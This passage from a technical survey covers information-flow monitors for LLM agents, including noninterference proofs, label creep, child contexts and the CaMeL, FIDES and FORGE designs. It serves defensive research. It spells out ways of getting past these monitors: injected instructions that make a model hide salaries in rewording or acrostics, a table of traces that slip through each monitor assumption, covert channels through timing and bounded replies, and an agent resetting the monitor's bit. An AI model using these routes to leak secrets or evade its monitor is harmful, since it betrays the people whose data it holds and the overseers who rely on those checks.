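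Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules and Agent-C approves the next call, the trace still satisfies the rules with that call added. They tested the system on simulated customer-service work for a shop and an airline. Conformance with the written policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policies also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

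The theorem predicts the perfect scores, which measure whether traces conform to the rules. One of the shop's policies requires the agent to identify a customer before looking up an order, and that sequence of calls is a large part of what the shop wants. The rule about secrets uses the sequence of calls as a proxy for a requirement about information, so perfect conformance does not by itself show that nothing leaked.

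A formula can also differ from the sentence it is meant to express. One requirement in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* is that a send after untrusted reading needs a fresh confirmation. The formula beside it, in the symbols used here, is (¬send U confirm) ∨ □¬send, where U means "until" and ∨ means "or". This forbids any send before the first confirmation, whether or not the agent has read anything untrusted, and permits every send after that confirmation.

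### Why the rule prevents leaks

Schneider does not prove that this particular rule prevents leaks. The argument here is a reconstruction, not a published theorem. It shows that the one-bit monitor guarantees noninterference towards the outsider under five assumptions:

1. Secret data reaches the agent only through events that the monitor records as secret reads.
2. The monitor records every use of a channel to the outsider as an external send.
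3. When the session starts, neither the model's context nor any store that it can reach without a secret read contains anything derived from secrets.
4. The monitor checks each call before the call runs, and treats a call that both reads and sends as both.
5. Whether and when a secret read happens does not itself depend on the secret.

For any public inputs p and any two versions of the secret data, s₀ and s₁, we can run the assistant once with each version, using the same random numbers to choose the model's tokens in both runs. The comparison is fair because the secret does not affect which random numbers come up.

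The two runs start in the same state, since nothing in the starting state derives from secrets, and they remain identical as long as neither has reached a secret read. The model receives the same text and random numbers in both, so it requests the same call. If that call is not a secret read, its result contains no secret data and is the same in both runs. The caterer has received the same messages in both, so any reply from the caterer is also the same.

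The runs can therefore diverge only at a secret read. By the fifth assumption, either both runs make their first secret read at the same step k, or neither run reads a secret. If neither does, the two runs are identical to the end. Otherwise, b is 1 from step k onwards in both runs. The monitor recognises every channel to the caterer and checks each call before it is made, so the caterer receives nothing more from either run.

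In both cases the caterer receives the same messages up to the same point, followed by the same silence. This is true for every choice of random numbers, so the probabilities also agree:

Out(p, s₀) = Out(p, s₁), for every p, s₀ and s₁.

This is probabilistic noninterference with a tolerance δ of zero.

The proof does not assume that the model behaves well, and it holds even if an attacker has taken complete control of the model through a prompt injection. The model may translate the salaries into Portuguese, encode them as digits or hide them in the first letters of a menu request, but the monitor still refuses the email because its decision does not depend on the text. A rule that also inspects outgoing text, and lets an email through if it seems free of secrets, loses this protection against rewording.

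### A trace that breaks each assumption

If a leak gets past the rule, at least one of the five assumptions has failed. Each can fail in a run of only one or two tool calls.

| Assumption that fails | Trace that the rule allows | What the caterer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor records every secret read | Search all files for "Thursday"; the result includes a row from `salaries.xlsx`; email the result | One employee's pay |
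| The monitor records every send | Read `salaries.xlsx`; create a calendar entry with the wage bill in its title and the caterer as a guest | The wage bill, from the automatic invitation |
| The session starts clean | Start a session whose context includes a saved note on the bonus pool; email the note | The bonus pool |
| The check comes first and covers combined calls | Call a tool that emails a file, with `salaries.xlsx` as the file | Everyone's pay |
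| Secret reads do not depend on the secret | Read `dismissals.txt`, which a detector marks as secret only if it contains a name; email the usual lunch order | That nobody is about to lose their job |

The search and the calendar entry get through because the operator's list of events is incomplete. When Schneider introduced the rule, he warned that there may be many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of a send has to include them all. The same is true of reads. A cautious operator can treat every tool as both a secret read and a send until someone has examined it, but then the agent could not call any unexamined tool.

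A monitor can miss more violations because its rules don't cover them than because it misreads events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports a test in which a monitor replayed 5,435 recorded runs where customer-service agents had broken a procedure. It caught 75.1% of them. Giving it perfect information about whether the decisive action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%, and its rules did not cover the remaining violations. The runs involved procedures such as those of banks and libraries, so the percentages are weak evidence about leaks of secrets.

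The guarantee also assumes that the agent cannot write to the monitor's variables, as Schneider requires of any program under supervision. Otherwise, an agent that can run commands on the machine where the monitor stores b could set b back to 0.

Run C breaks the assumption of a clean start, because `notes.txt` already contains the salary summary when the second session begins. Bell and LaPadula's rule would have stopped the first session from writing that file, since `notes.txt` has no classification and writing a salary summary to it is a write down. The agent rule covers only external sends, so it allows the write. Brewer and Nash noticed the same problem among analysts. One analyst could copy an oil company's information into a bank's dataset, and a second, who works for the rival oil company, could read it there. They prevented this by restricting writes. An operator could likewise forbid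 the assistant to write any file after a secret read, or could carry the secret label over to the file.

A concurrent second session causes the same problem if each session has its own bit. Kamath and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no other process changes the tools' data during a run.

Several published versions of the rule fail to stop a single call that both reads a file and sends data. In Schneider's two-state machine, such a call moves the machine to the "file read" state and goes ahead. Agent-C's Seq has the same gap because it requires the read to come strictly before the send. The formula with ◆ closes the gap because ◆ includes the current step, provided the monitor can detect that the call does both. With a tool that runs arbitrary code it usually can't, since one command can open a file and post it to a website. If the operator classifies such a tool as both a read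 and a send, the monitor will refuse every use of it. Cutting the tool off from the network is usually better, because the monitor can then treat it as only a read.

The dismissals example works like Invariant Labs' rule about personal information, which also decides from a tool result's content whether it was sensitive. If the file contains a name, the detector marks it, the monitor blocks the lunch order, and a caterer who knows how the system works learns from the missing order that someone is about to be dismissed. One missing order reveals one bit. An assistant that sends fifteen routine messages in a session can reveal up to four bits, because the monitor can start blocking at any of the fifteen or never start, which makes sixteen possibilities. Marking files as secret by file name, whatever they contain, removes this leak.

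The user's habits can cause the same leak. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to open `salaries.xlsx` only in years with a bonus. The caterer can then infer from the missing order that there is a bonus. The formal definition does not count this as a leak, because it treats the manager's request as a public input and holds it fixed.

### "After" and "because of"

In run A the rule blocks a booking unrelated to pay, even though all five assumptions are true. The proof relies only on the email coming after the secret read, not on what the booking says or why the assistant wrote it. The rule treats everything after the read as if the read caused it.

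A monitor that records only the kinds of events must refuse every external send after a secret read if it has to be safe for every possible agent. Suppose it allowed one such send. Another agent could go through the same kinds of events but make that send only if the bonus pool exceeds 200,000 euros, and otherwise stop. The monitor would have to allow this send too, because its record would be the same, and the caterer would learn about the bonus pool from whether the email arrives. The plain rule refuses only external sends after a secret read, so it is the most permissive safe monitor of this type.

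A monitor can safely allow run A's email only with further assurance that the salaries influenced neither the number twelve nor the decision to write to the caterer. That assurance could be based on a record of each value's source, an estimate of what influenced the model, or a guarantee about how the agent makes its decisions. Each of these can be wrong in ways that a list of event kinds cannot.

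## Harmless sends that the rule blocks

The rule blocks some emails that would have revealed nothing about pay to the caterer. This happens when the email uses nothing from the secret file, when it uses one harmless detail from it, or when the agent opened the file while looking for something else and discarded what it found.

Run A, the lunch booking that follows the wage question, illustrates the first situation. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case in Bench-Corp, its set of 20 simulated office tasks. A user asks the agent to check that an employee's personnel record is on file, log the check, and send all staff a routine notice. The user dictates the notice word for word, so nothing in the record can affect its text. But an agent that does the jobs in the order requested reads a confidential record before it writes to people who are not allowed to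 see it.

As an example of the second, suppose the caterer needs to know how many people work at the company, and the only source is `salaries.xlsx`, which has one row per employee. The assistant reads the file, counts forty rows and emails a booking for forty. This email does depend on the secret file, since a forty-first row would change the booking, so it fails noninterference if the whole file counts as secret. The block is needless only if someone with the authority to decide considers the headcount public. Bench-Corp has a similar task, in which the agent must find a new employee's onboarding buddy in a personnel file and email only the buddy's name.

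In the third situation, the assistant is looking for the date of the staff day. It opens `salaries.xlsx`, finds only pay data, then opens `agenda.txt` and emails the caterer the date given there. The record looks just like run A's, but the task didn't require the salary file. The email is harmless provided the assistant would have taken the date from the agenda whatever the spreadsheet contained.

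### Label creep

All three cases get worse as a session goes on, because the context's label can only become stricter. This problem, called label creep, predates language-model agents. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) describes LIO, a library for ordinary programs that keeps one current label and raises it above the label of everything the program has looked at. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) calls label creep a common problem of systems that track labels while a program runs.

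A longer task gives the agent more chances to read something secret, and one such read affects every later call. Suppose each call has a 5% chance of being a secret read, independently of the others. The chance that the bit b is 1 by the nth call is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 19% at the fourth call and 64% at the twentieth. On average, 12% of the calls in a four-call task are secret reads or come after one, compared with 39% in a twenty-call task.

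A single read can cause many blocks if a lot of work comes after it. In an example from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to complete a ten-item to-do list in an email. The label here is "untrusted" rather than "secret", but it spreads in the same way. Once the agent has read the email, the monitor stops all ten actions, and the user has to approve each one.

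Creep also affects real models. *Sightline* (2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and counted the needless labels that a cautious monitor adds to a tool call because of inputs that did not flow into it. Its method estimates which inputs did flow into each call. This removed half of the needless labels but missed flows in 3.9% of episodes.

### A simulation of label creep in teams of agents

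Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how far arranging a team of agents well can limit creep. They simulated labels and ran no language model. Their program generates random tasks and distributes each task's tool calls among the agents. Each task is a graph that shows which calls need the output of which others. Some calls introduce a "high-sensitivity" label. An agent acquires the label by making such a call or by receiving material from an agent that already has it, and keeps it until the task ends. Most of the experiments use the same 1,000 graphs of 20 calls each.

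They define utility loss as

utility loss = (calls that introduce the high label or run under it) / (all calls in the task).

This measure counts the calls a monitor might block, not the calls it would block. The office assistant's rule can block only external sends, and it allows the agent to read another file under the high label. The measure also counts the sensitive calls themselves, so if ten of a task's twenty calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% however one arranges the agents.

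Excess loss is how much more an arrangement loses than an ideal network, which has a direct link between any two agents whose calls depend on each other and no other links. With five agents, one sensitive call per task and 500 graphs of each size, excess loss grew as tasks went from 4 to 20 calls. The excess comes from relaying. In a ring, a message to the far side passes through the agents in between, and each of them picks up the label even if its own work has nothing to do with the secret. With four sensitive calls in a twenty-call task, the excess was about 3 percentage points for a ring, 4 for a hierarchy and 5 for a star, where every message goes through one coordinator.

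Across nine networks, denser ones almost always lost less utility. The rank correlation between loss and density, the share of possible links that exist, was −0.96. The sample is small, though, and the result partly follows from the simulation's design, because labels spread through intermediaries and a direct link avoids them. Loss also fell as the team grew from 5 to 20 agents, but the operator then has more links to watch. A fully connected team has 10 links with 5 agents and 190 with 20.

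Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as one dedicated banking agent, lowered the loss in every network compared with distributing them at random. But the excess loss rose in the networks that fell short of the ideal, because clustering the tools lowered the ideal network's loss more than theirs.

No arrangement removed the loss, because a call that needs sensitive output must run under the high label, and the agent that makes it keeps that label for later, unrelated calls. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot prevent the loss and that operators also need ways to lower labels deliberately. But their simulated agents never discard what they have read, so the study does not measure how much loss an operator could avoid by using contexts that are discarded after one read.

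### Why further reading cannot lift a block

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once the monitor has refused an agent's email, the agent cannot get it allowed by collecting more information. Their system, APPA, gives the agent's context a label that includes R, the set of people allowed to see everything the agent has read. When the agent reads a document whose permitted readers are R′, R becomes R ∩ R′, the people in both sets. A send is allowed only if all its recipients are in R.

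If the caterer is not in R, no further reads can unblock the email, because every read replaces R with a subset of itself. Rereading the public agenda leaves R unchanged, and reading another restricted file may shrink it. Further reads can't unblock the email under the one-bit monitor either, since no call sets b back to 0 within a session.

When a rule requires an earlier event, the agent may be able to satisfy it after being blocked. For example, if a policy says that the agent must log a clearance before emailing contract terms, the agent can log it and try again. But the agent cannot undo a read. In APPA, a send blocked because of its label can go ahead only if an authority approves that particular call or a trusted program turns the data into something with a less strict label.

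Models do not always work this out. Kolluri and colleagues report that in most of their unsuccessful runs, the agent kept attempting actions that failed the policy check and made no progress. A remedy that leaves the rule unchanged must therefore take effect before the secret enters the context that will write the email.

### Sending before reading

If the user asks for the wage bill and the lunch booking in one message, the assistant can send the booking email before it reads any secret. The proof for the one-bit monitor then covers the email without any new security assumption. If the assistant reads the secret first, the monitor blocks the email, so the booking is left unfinished but no secret leaks through it.

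Under the rule in *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), an agent may take an action only if everyone whose information has influenced the agent is permitted to take that action. In the paper's method, exposure planning, a planner searches for an order of reads and actions in which the rule allows each action when it occurs, and it may move some reads into separate branches. Suppose Ann may change the customer list but not the price list, and Ben may change the price list but not the customer list. An agent that reads a document from each before acting can change neither list. It can instead read Ann's document, change the customer list, and then read Ben's document and change the price list in a branch that has not seen Ann's. If a single action must combine both documents, no permitted plan exists. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt checked the method on finite models of plans, not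 on a working language-model planner.

Kolluri and colleagues have the language model do the planning. Their agent, Prudentia, receives each tool's policy and the current label of its context. Untrusted material stays hidden behind named variables. The agent is designed to submit a plan before revealing any of it, stating why it needs the content and which calls it will make afterwards.

Reordering cannot help with the headcount email, because the assistant has to read the spreadsheet before it can write the email. It also cannot help in run A, because the user mentioned lunch only after the assistant had answered the question about wages. Even when the agent can send early, it may not be able to correct a mistake later. If the number of guests changes after the assistant has read the salaries, the rule blocks the follow-up email.

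### Dividing the work between agents

An operator can instead give the salary file to one agent and the email tool to another. In run A, the user asks the first agent about the wage bill and the second about lunch. The second agent has never read the salaries, so its bit is 0 and the booking goes out. This works only if no information passes from the first agent to the second, and cooperating agents usually need to share some.

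Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, calculate how much such an exchange can leak. One agent holds a project's private source code and has no network access. It sends research questions to a second agent, which can search the web but cannot read the project. If everything the first agent sends fits into a fixed k bytes, the outside world can learn at most 8k bits about the code, no matter how much the second agent sends out. The message length must also be fixed, because a varying length would itself carry information.

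The bound may be larger than it sounds. A 100-byte question can carry 800 bits, enough for forty six-digit salaries at about 20 bits each. The calculation assumes that the agents have no other connection, such as a shared folder or the timing of their messages, and L3M does not yet enforce a limit on these flows. That assumption can fail. Gregory and colleagues mention a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents communicated over shared channels and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

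### Reading in a disposable context

A single assistant can get much the same separation by starting a temporary copy of itself (a child context) that reads the secret, returns a short answer and ends. LIO's toLabeled operation is an older form of this. It runs a computation in a separate context and then restores the program's previous label.

In APPA, the child starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and with the parent's label. Without the inherited label, an assistant that had already read the salaries could start a child with a clean label and have it send the email. While the child works, its reads affect only its own label. If the parent abandons the child, the parent's label stays as it was, which is useful when an exploratory read turns up nothing. Abandoning the child discards its conversation but doesn't undo any emails it has sent or files it has written.

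For a child that does report back, the parent fixes the form of the answer before the child reads anything. APPA accepts yes-or-no answers, numbers within a fixed range and choices from a fixed list, among other bounded forms, but no free text. Run A then goes as follows:

1. The user asks for the total wage bill. The parent starts a child and lists eight permitted replies, such as "answered", "file missing" and "figures incomplete".
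2. The child reads `salaries.xlsx`. Its own bit b becomes 1, so it cannot email the caterer.
3. The child displays the total to the user without passing it through the parent, and returns "answered".
4. The monitor checks that the reply is on the list, gives it to the parent and deletes the child's context.
5. The user asks for lunch. The parent's bit is still 0, so it reads `agenda.txt` and emails the caterer a booking for twelve.

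A reply chosen from n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits, so a reply chosen from these eight carries at most 3 bits. Suppose the bonus pool is equally likely to be any of 1,000 amounts. An outsider who hasn't seen the reply has a 0.1% chance of guessing it. Even if a malicious child encoded the pool in its reply and the parent's email revealed that reply, the outsider's chance would rise to at most 0.8%, because the eight replies allow at most eight different best guesses.

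| What the child may return | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One fixed word, whatever happens | 0 bits |
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of eight status words | 3 bits |
| A whole number from 1 to 200 | 7.6 bits |
| 100 characters of lower-case letters and spaces | 475 bits |

These limits apply to each child, so an operator also has to limit the number of children. Seven children with eight possible replies each can carry 21 bits, enough for any six-digit figure. Failures and delays can also carry information. If the parent can tell a crash from the eight replies, there are nine possible outcomes, and more if it can also tell a quick reply from a slow one. In a similar design, Eisenach and colleagues have a child read an untrusted web page and answer yes, no or unclear, with every failure or timeout converted to "unclear". The page then has at most 1.6 bits of influence over the parent, provided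 the timing reveals nothing.

Limiting the size of an answer does not make it public. Kravchenko and colleagues say that their check declassifies nothing and that the deployment's policy must set the returned value's label. In run A, the parent's bit stays at 0 because the operator has decided that up to three bits may pass. Without that decision, the reply would carry the child's label and the monitor would block the booking. To keep noninterference, the operator would have to allow only one possible reply, delivered at a fixed time. That would be enough for run A, since the parent does not need to know whether the wage question went well. However, the parent must not learn the total another way, such as from a user who types it into the conversation.

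*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system whose labels reflect how much information an answer can carry. The main model can question an isolated model whose output must follow a fixed format. The result's label records whether it is a yes-or-no value, a choice from a list or free text, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no value where it would reject free text.

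A child context can also return the headcount that the caterer needs, as a whole number from 1 to 200. The format check can't confirm that the number is the headcount, so a child misled by a hidden instruction could return 62 to reveal that the highest salary is 62,000 euros.

On Bench-Corp, APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the tasks with child contexts and 56.5% with them switched off. No attack succeeded in either case. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the benchmark to exercise APPA's own mechanisms, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary office work.

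## Labels on individual values instead of one label for everything read

In run A, using a child context lets the lunch email pass the rule because the conversation that writes the email has never contained the salaries. Value-level tracking aims for the same result within a single assistant. Each value has its own label, and the monitor checks the labels of the values that went into an email. The approach is decades older than language-model agents and suits ordinary programs, where software can follow a value from one instruction to the next. Nobody can follow a value through a language model that way, so the designs below mostly keep secret or untrusted data away from the model that decides what to do.

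### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave labels the mathematical form that agent designers still use. Her model contains storage objects, such as files and program variables, and processes that move information between them. Each object has a label. An operation, written ⊔ here, combines two labels, and a relation → fixes which flows are allowed: A → B means that information labelled A may enter something labelled B. If a program computes a value f(a₁, …, aₙ), the value's label is

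label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ),

and the program may put that value into an object b only if this combined label → label(b).

Denning shows that ⊔ has to be the join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both of its inputs. If the combined label were less strict than a's, a system might allow c := a + b while forbidding c := a, and a program could get around the ban by running the first statement with b set to zero. The combined label also can't be stricter than necessary. If a and b may each flow into objects with c's label, a program can copy them there separately and then multiply the copies, so the rules already permit the combination. If the set of labels is finite and includes a lowest label for constants, the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a join.

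Costa and colleagues use a richer lattice for agents than the two labels "public" and "secret". Their confidentiality label, like APPA's, is the set of permitted readers, and joining two sets leaves the readers who are in both. Their integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the join is "untrusted" if either input is.

Suppose the office assistant drafts a message that combines a price from the caterer's menu page with the wage bill from `salaries.xlsx`. Anyone may read the menu page, but an outsider wrote it. The spreadsheet is trustworthy, but only the manager and the accountant may read it. The draft's label is

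(untrusted, everyone) ⊔ (trusted, {manager, accountant}) = (untrusted, {manager, accountant}).

The assistant may send this draft to the accountant but not to the caterer, and the draft should not influence any payment. If the second source had been medical notes that only the manager and the insurer may read, only the manager would have been allowed to read a draft that combined them with the salaries.

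In run A, the address comes from the user's request, and the day and the number of guests come from `agenda.txt`. All three labels are (trusted, everyone), so their join is too, and the monitor can allow the email even though the assistant has read the salaries. In run B, the summary takes the spreadsheet's label, so the monitor blocks it. The headcount email from the previous section also stays blocked, because Denning's join depends only on the inputs, not on the function, and a count of the rows therefore gets the same label as the salaries.

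Denning's model can also express the one-bit monitor and "no write down". A process can have its own label, which may depend on what it has read so far. The process may read an object a and write an object b only if label(a) → label(process) → label(b).

### Why a language model defeats ordinary tracking

Taint tracking in an ordinary program relies on the program's instructions. When a program runs `total = wages + bonus`, the tracker gives `total` the labels of both `wages` and `bonus`. A language model computes each token of its reply from its whole context, and no instruction shows which parts affected the token. Any of them may have, so a tracker that joins labels in the same way gives the token every label in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, an extreme form of label creep in which every piece of data carries every label.

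Comparing texts doesn't show where a value came from either. The agenda and the booking email both contain the word "twelve", but a model that has also read the spreadsheet could have written "twelve" in the email because the spreadsheet lists twelve directors.

The safe default is therefore context-level tracking, which gives everything the model writes the join of the labels on everything it has read. Costa and colleagues do this in their basic planner, the software that decides at each step whether to query the model, run a tool or finish. When the model calls a tool, the choice of tool and every argument get the context's label. In run A, the words "caterer", "Thursday" and "twelve" each get the label (trusted, {manager, accountant}), and the monitor blocks the email.

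This planner can label each argument separately, but it gives the same verdict on run A as the bit b. The labels on a call's arguments can differ only if something other than the model supplied the values. *Sightline* instead estimates which messages influenced a reply and keeps only their labels, but an estimate can miss a flow.

### Splitting the work between two models

In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, an agent with two models. As *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes it, a privileged model receives the user's instructions, plans and calls tools, but never processes untrusted data. A quarantined model processes that data and has no tools. Because the quarantined model's free text could carry an injected instruction, the software stores it in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. For example, the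 quarantined model finds an address in an email, the software stores it as `$VAR`, and the privileged model requests a message to `$VAR` without seeing the address. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that in such designs ordinary software looks up the value only when the call runs.

This makes labels useful again, because software now moves data from a tool to a variable and on to another tool, and it can carry a label at every step. A model still processes the data between tools, but it receives a short, explicit list of inputs. Its answer gets the join of those inputs' labels rather than the join of every label in the conversation.

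Garby and colleagues explain that separating the models keeps an attacker from controlling which actions the agent takes, while labels keep data from reaching the wrong sink. Suppose the plan gives the quarantined model an email and the user's private notes and tells it to draft a reply. A hidden instruction in the email can't make this model call a tool, but it can make the model copy the notes into the draft, which the plan then sends. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares two agents that run the same plan, one with labels and one without. In the labelled agent, an answer from the quarantined model is private if any of its inputs is private. A draft based on the notes is therefore labelled private, and a monitor can use that label to stop it from being sent.

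### CaMeL: the plan as a program

In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the privileged model writes the plan as a program, based on the user's request, before it has read any of the data. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and passes text to the quarantined model where the program requires it. Each value has its own labels, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* stresses that the interpreter, not a model, sets them.

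Run A contains two requests, so CaMeL would run two programs. In simplified notation, with `ask` standing for a query to the quarantined model, they could look like this:

```
pay    = read_file("salaries.xlsx")
total  = ask("Add up the salaries", pay)
show_user(total)

agenda = read_file("agenda.txt")
lunch  = ask("Which day, and how many guests?", agenda)
send_email("caterer", lunch)
```

The interpreter keeps the following labels as it goes:

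| Step | Value | Who may read it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the salary file | `pay` | manager, accountant | |
| Add up the salaries | `total` | manager, accountant | |
| Show the manager the total | | | Allowed, because the manager may read `total` |
| Read the agenda | `agenda` | everyone | |
| Extract the day and number | `lunch` | everyone | |
| Email the caterer | | | Allowed, because the caterer may read `lunch` |

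The booking can still go out after the salary read because no chain of assignments leads from `pay` to `lunch`. In run B, the program would have to pass `pay` to the quarantined model for a summary. The summary would take the label of `pay`, and the interpreter would refuse the email. A hidden instruction on the caterer's menu page couldn't make the privileged model write such a program, because that model never reads the page.

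The example depends on what the privileged model knows when it writes the second program. If the application adds the wage bill to the conversation as an ordinary chat message, the model reads it before planning the lunch order. It could then write the figure into the program as fixed text, which an interpreter would normally treat as public. The application has to keep such answers out of the privileged model's context or give the program's fixed text the label of that context. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that serve a series of requests, runs each reading step in a model with no tools and no plan memory. That model receives only an objective and a list of inputs, and must reply in a prescribed form. If the inputs don't contain the answer, it is supposed to return an explicit failure instead of guessing.

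Labels that track only data flow also miss information that leaks through which branch a program takes. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to catch these leaks.

### FIDES: hidden variables and the price of looking

CaMeL's plan comes before the data. In Costa and colleagues' FIDES, the model keeps planning one step at a time, and the software hides only those results that would make the context's label stricter. When a tool returns a result, FIDES does the following:

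1. It reads the label on each field of the result. A single result may have a public date and a secret amount.
2. It compares each label with the label of the conversation so far. A field whose label is no stricter goes into the conversation as plain text.
3. It stores any other field under a new name, such as `#read_file_0`, and puts only the name into the conversation.

The context's label doesn't change. When the model later uses one of these names as an argument in a tool call, FIDES fills in the stored value, which keeps its own label. The choice of call can therefore be trusted even when the text the call sends is untrusted.

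If the model needs information from a variable, it can call a tool named `inspect`, which adds the variable's contents to the conversation and makes the context's label correspondingly stricter. It can instead send a question about the variable to an isolated model, which stores its answer as a new variable. The answer's label is the join of the context's label and the labels of all variables used in the question.

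FIDES can check two policies before each tool call. The first, for consequential actions such as payments, requires the choice of tool and all its arguments to be trusted. The second, for confidentiality, requires everyone who will receive an argument to have permission to read it. An operator can loosen the first policy for a particular tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but accepting an untrusted body.

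Costa and colleagues point out that the second policy alone does not stop prompt injections, though it limits the damage they can do. Under the first policy alone, secret data can leave only when no untrusted data has influenced the call, so they reason that such a release can be assumed to be intentional. That is fair when the concern is attacks, but the assistant can also make mistakes. If it confuses two recipients in run B without having read anything untrusted, the email satisfies the first policy, and only the second stops it.

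In run A the context starts as (trusted, everyone). The assistant reads `salaries.xlsx`, FIDES stores the contents as `#read_file_0`, and the isolated model adds up the salaries and stores the total as `#query_llm_0`. The user now wants to know the total. The published algorithm fills in variables in tool calls but not in the final reply, so the assistant would have to inspect the variable to state the total. After that, only the manager and the accountant could read anything the assistant wrote, and FIDES would block the lunch email. The application can avoid this by providing a tool that displays a variable on the user's screen. The manager may read the total, so FIDES allows the call, and the context remains (trusted, everyone).

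When the user asks for lunch, the assistant reads `agenda.txt`. The file's label is no stricter than the context's, so the text goes straight into the conversation and the model writes the booking itself. Each argument of the email is labeled (trusted, everyone), and both policies allow the email. CaMeL would keep the agenda away from the planning model, but FIDES lets the model read it. This helps if the agenda contains something the user didn't anticipate, such as lunch having moved to Friday.

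Whether run A succeeds under FIDES depends on how the operator configures it. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data and relied on the policies to protect confidentiality. The salary file is trusted, so under that setting it would have gone straight into the conversation, and the confidentiality policy would have blocked the lunch email, as the event-order rule does.

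Costa and colleagues prove that, for a fixed sequence of calls, secrets do not alter what reaches public places. Their security theorem does not cover secrets that affect which sequence the agent chooses. They judged full noninterference too restrictive to enforce because it would essentially forbid public writes after secret reads.

### FORGE: dependencies as a graph

Palumbo and colleagues leave the agent's design alone. Their system, FORGE, is a monitor that surrounds an existing agent and records a graph of its run. The nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an arrow from one event to another means that the second may depend on the first. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Each Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, and the conclusion holds whenever all the conditions do.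 Adapted to the office assistant, the rules are

```
HasSecret(e) :- SecretRead(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first rule marks every secret read. The second marks any event that depends on a marked one. Because this rule refers to itself, it follows chains of any length, such as from the spreadsheet to a summary, a translation and then an email. The third denies any external send that is marked. Datalog suits a monitor because evaluating the rules on a finite record always finishes and gives a single answer.

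Palumbo and colleagues' own example also marks events that depend on untrusted input, and it denies a send only if it has both marks. Their version stops run B if the caterer's menu page contained a hidden instruction, but it lets the email go out if the assistant merely confused two recipients and had read nothing untrusted.

These rules track individual values only as precisely as `DependsOn` records dependencies. When a model produces a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the history that the model received. A tool call depends on the message that requested it, and a result depends on its call. In run A, the spreadsheet is in the history the model received when it requested the email to the caterer, so `HasSecret` holds for the email and FORGE denies it.

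When a single assistant does one thing at a time and keeps its whole conversation, each event depends on exactly the events that came before it. Each model message depends on everything before it, and each call and result depends on the message that led to it. FORGE records a user's message as depending on the last message the user saw, which in turn depends on everything earlier. `HasSecret(a)` is therefore true exactly when a secret read came before a, and the three Datalog rules forbid the same runs as □(external send → ¬◆ secret read).

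Palumbo and colleagues describe the link from the assistant's reply to the user's next message as a convention, since the reply does not mechanically produce what the user types. Under this convention, if the application trims the conversation after the wage question so that the model sees only the lunch request and the agenda, the lunch request still depends on the assistant's answer about wages, which depends on the spreadsheet. FORGE would therefore still deny the booking.

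Palumbo and colleagues call the relation "may-depend". An unnecessary arrow makes FORGE block more than it needs to, and if an arrow is missing, FORGE doesn't account for part of what influenced an action.

The graph improves on a list when several agents work at once. Suppose a payroll agent working for the accountant reads `salaries.xlsx` at 9:00, and an events agent working for the office manager emails the caterer at 9:05. A monitor with one bit for the whole system blocks the email because the read came first. FORGE allows it because no path in its graph leads from the read to the email. If the payroll agent had sent the events agent a message at 9:03, that message would have created a path, and FORGE would deny the email even if the message contained only the word "done". FORGE still relies on the order of events, but only among events connected by a path.

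Concurrency also means that an email could reach the monitor before the record of the read that influenced it. FORGE numbers its updates and does not decide whether to allow an action until the graph contains everything that led to it. This works only if each monitored operation registers its events before anything can use them. An operation that starts hidden parallel tasks may break that condition.

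### Checking where a single argument came from

Although the model mixes its sources, FORGE can still check some arguments by comparing them with trusted text. Under a second policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote, an agent that has read untrusted data may still send something if every destination appears in the user's request or in records that the operator maintains. If the user named `orders@caterer.example`, the agent may send to that address, and there is no need to know whether the model copied it from the request or from untrusted data.

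The same method doesn't work for the body of an email, which the model writes from scratch. Suppose the user asks the assistant to write to the caterer, and a hidden instruction on the menu page makes the assistant add everyone's pay to the email. The destination rule alone allows this email because the user named the caterer and the rule restricts only where data goes, not which data is sent.

Origin can also be too coarse a test of an argument. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the agent has to get the file's name from a listing that a tool returns, and the attacker's preferred target is in the same listing, so both names have the same origin. Palumbo and colleagues' policy therefore works out the largest file from the listing and requires the agent's choice to match. The rule had to be corrected because a new listing can change which file is largest. After the agent deletes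 the right file, a fresh listing has a new largest file, so the agent could delete one file after another. A search that returns only the attacker's chosen file also makes that file the largest. The corrected rule refuses the deletion if any listing in the context has a different largest file.

### What else has to work

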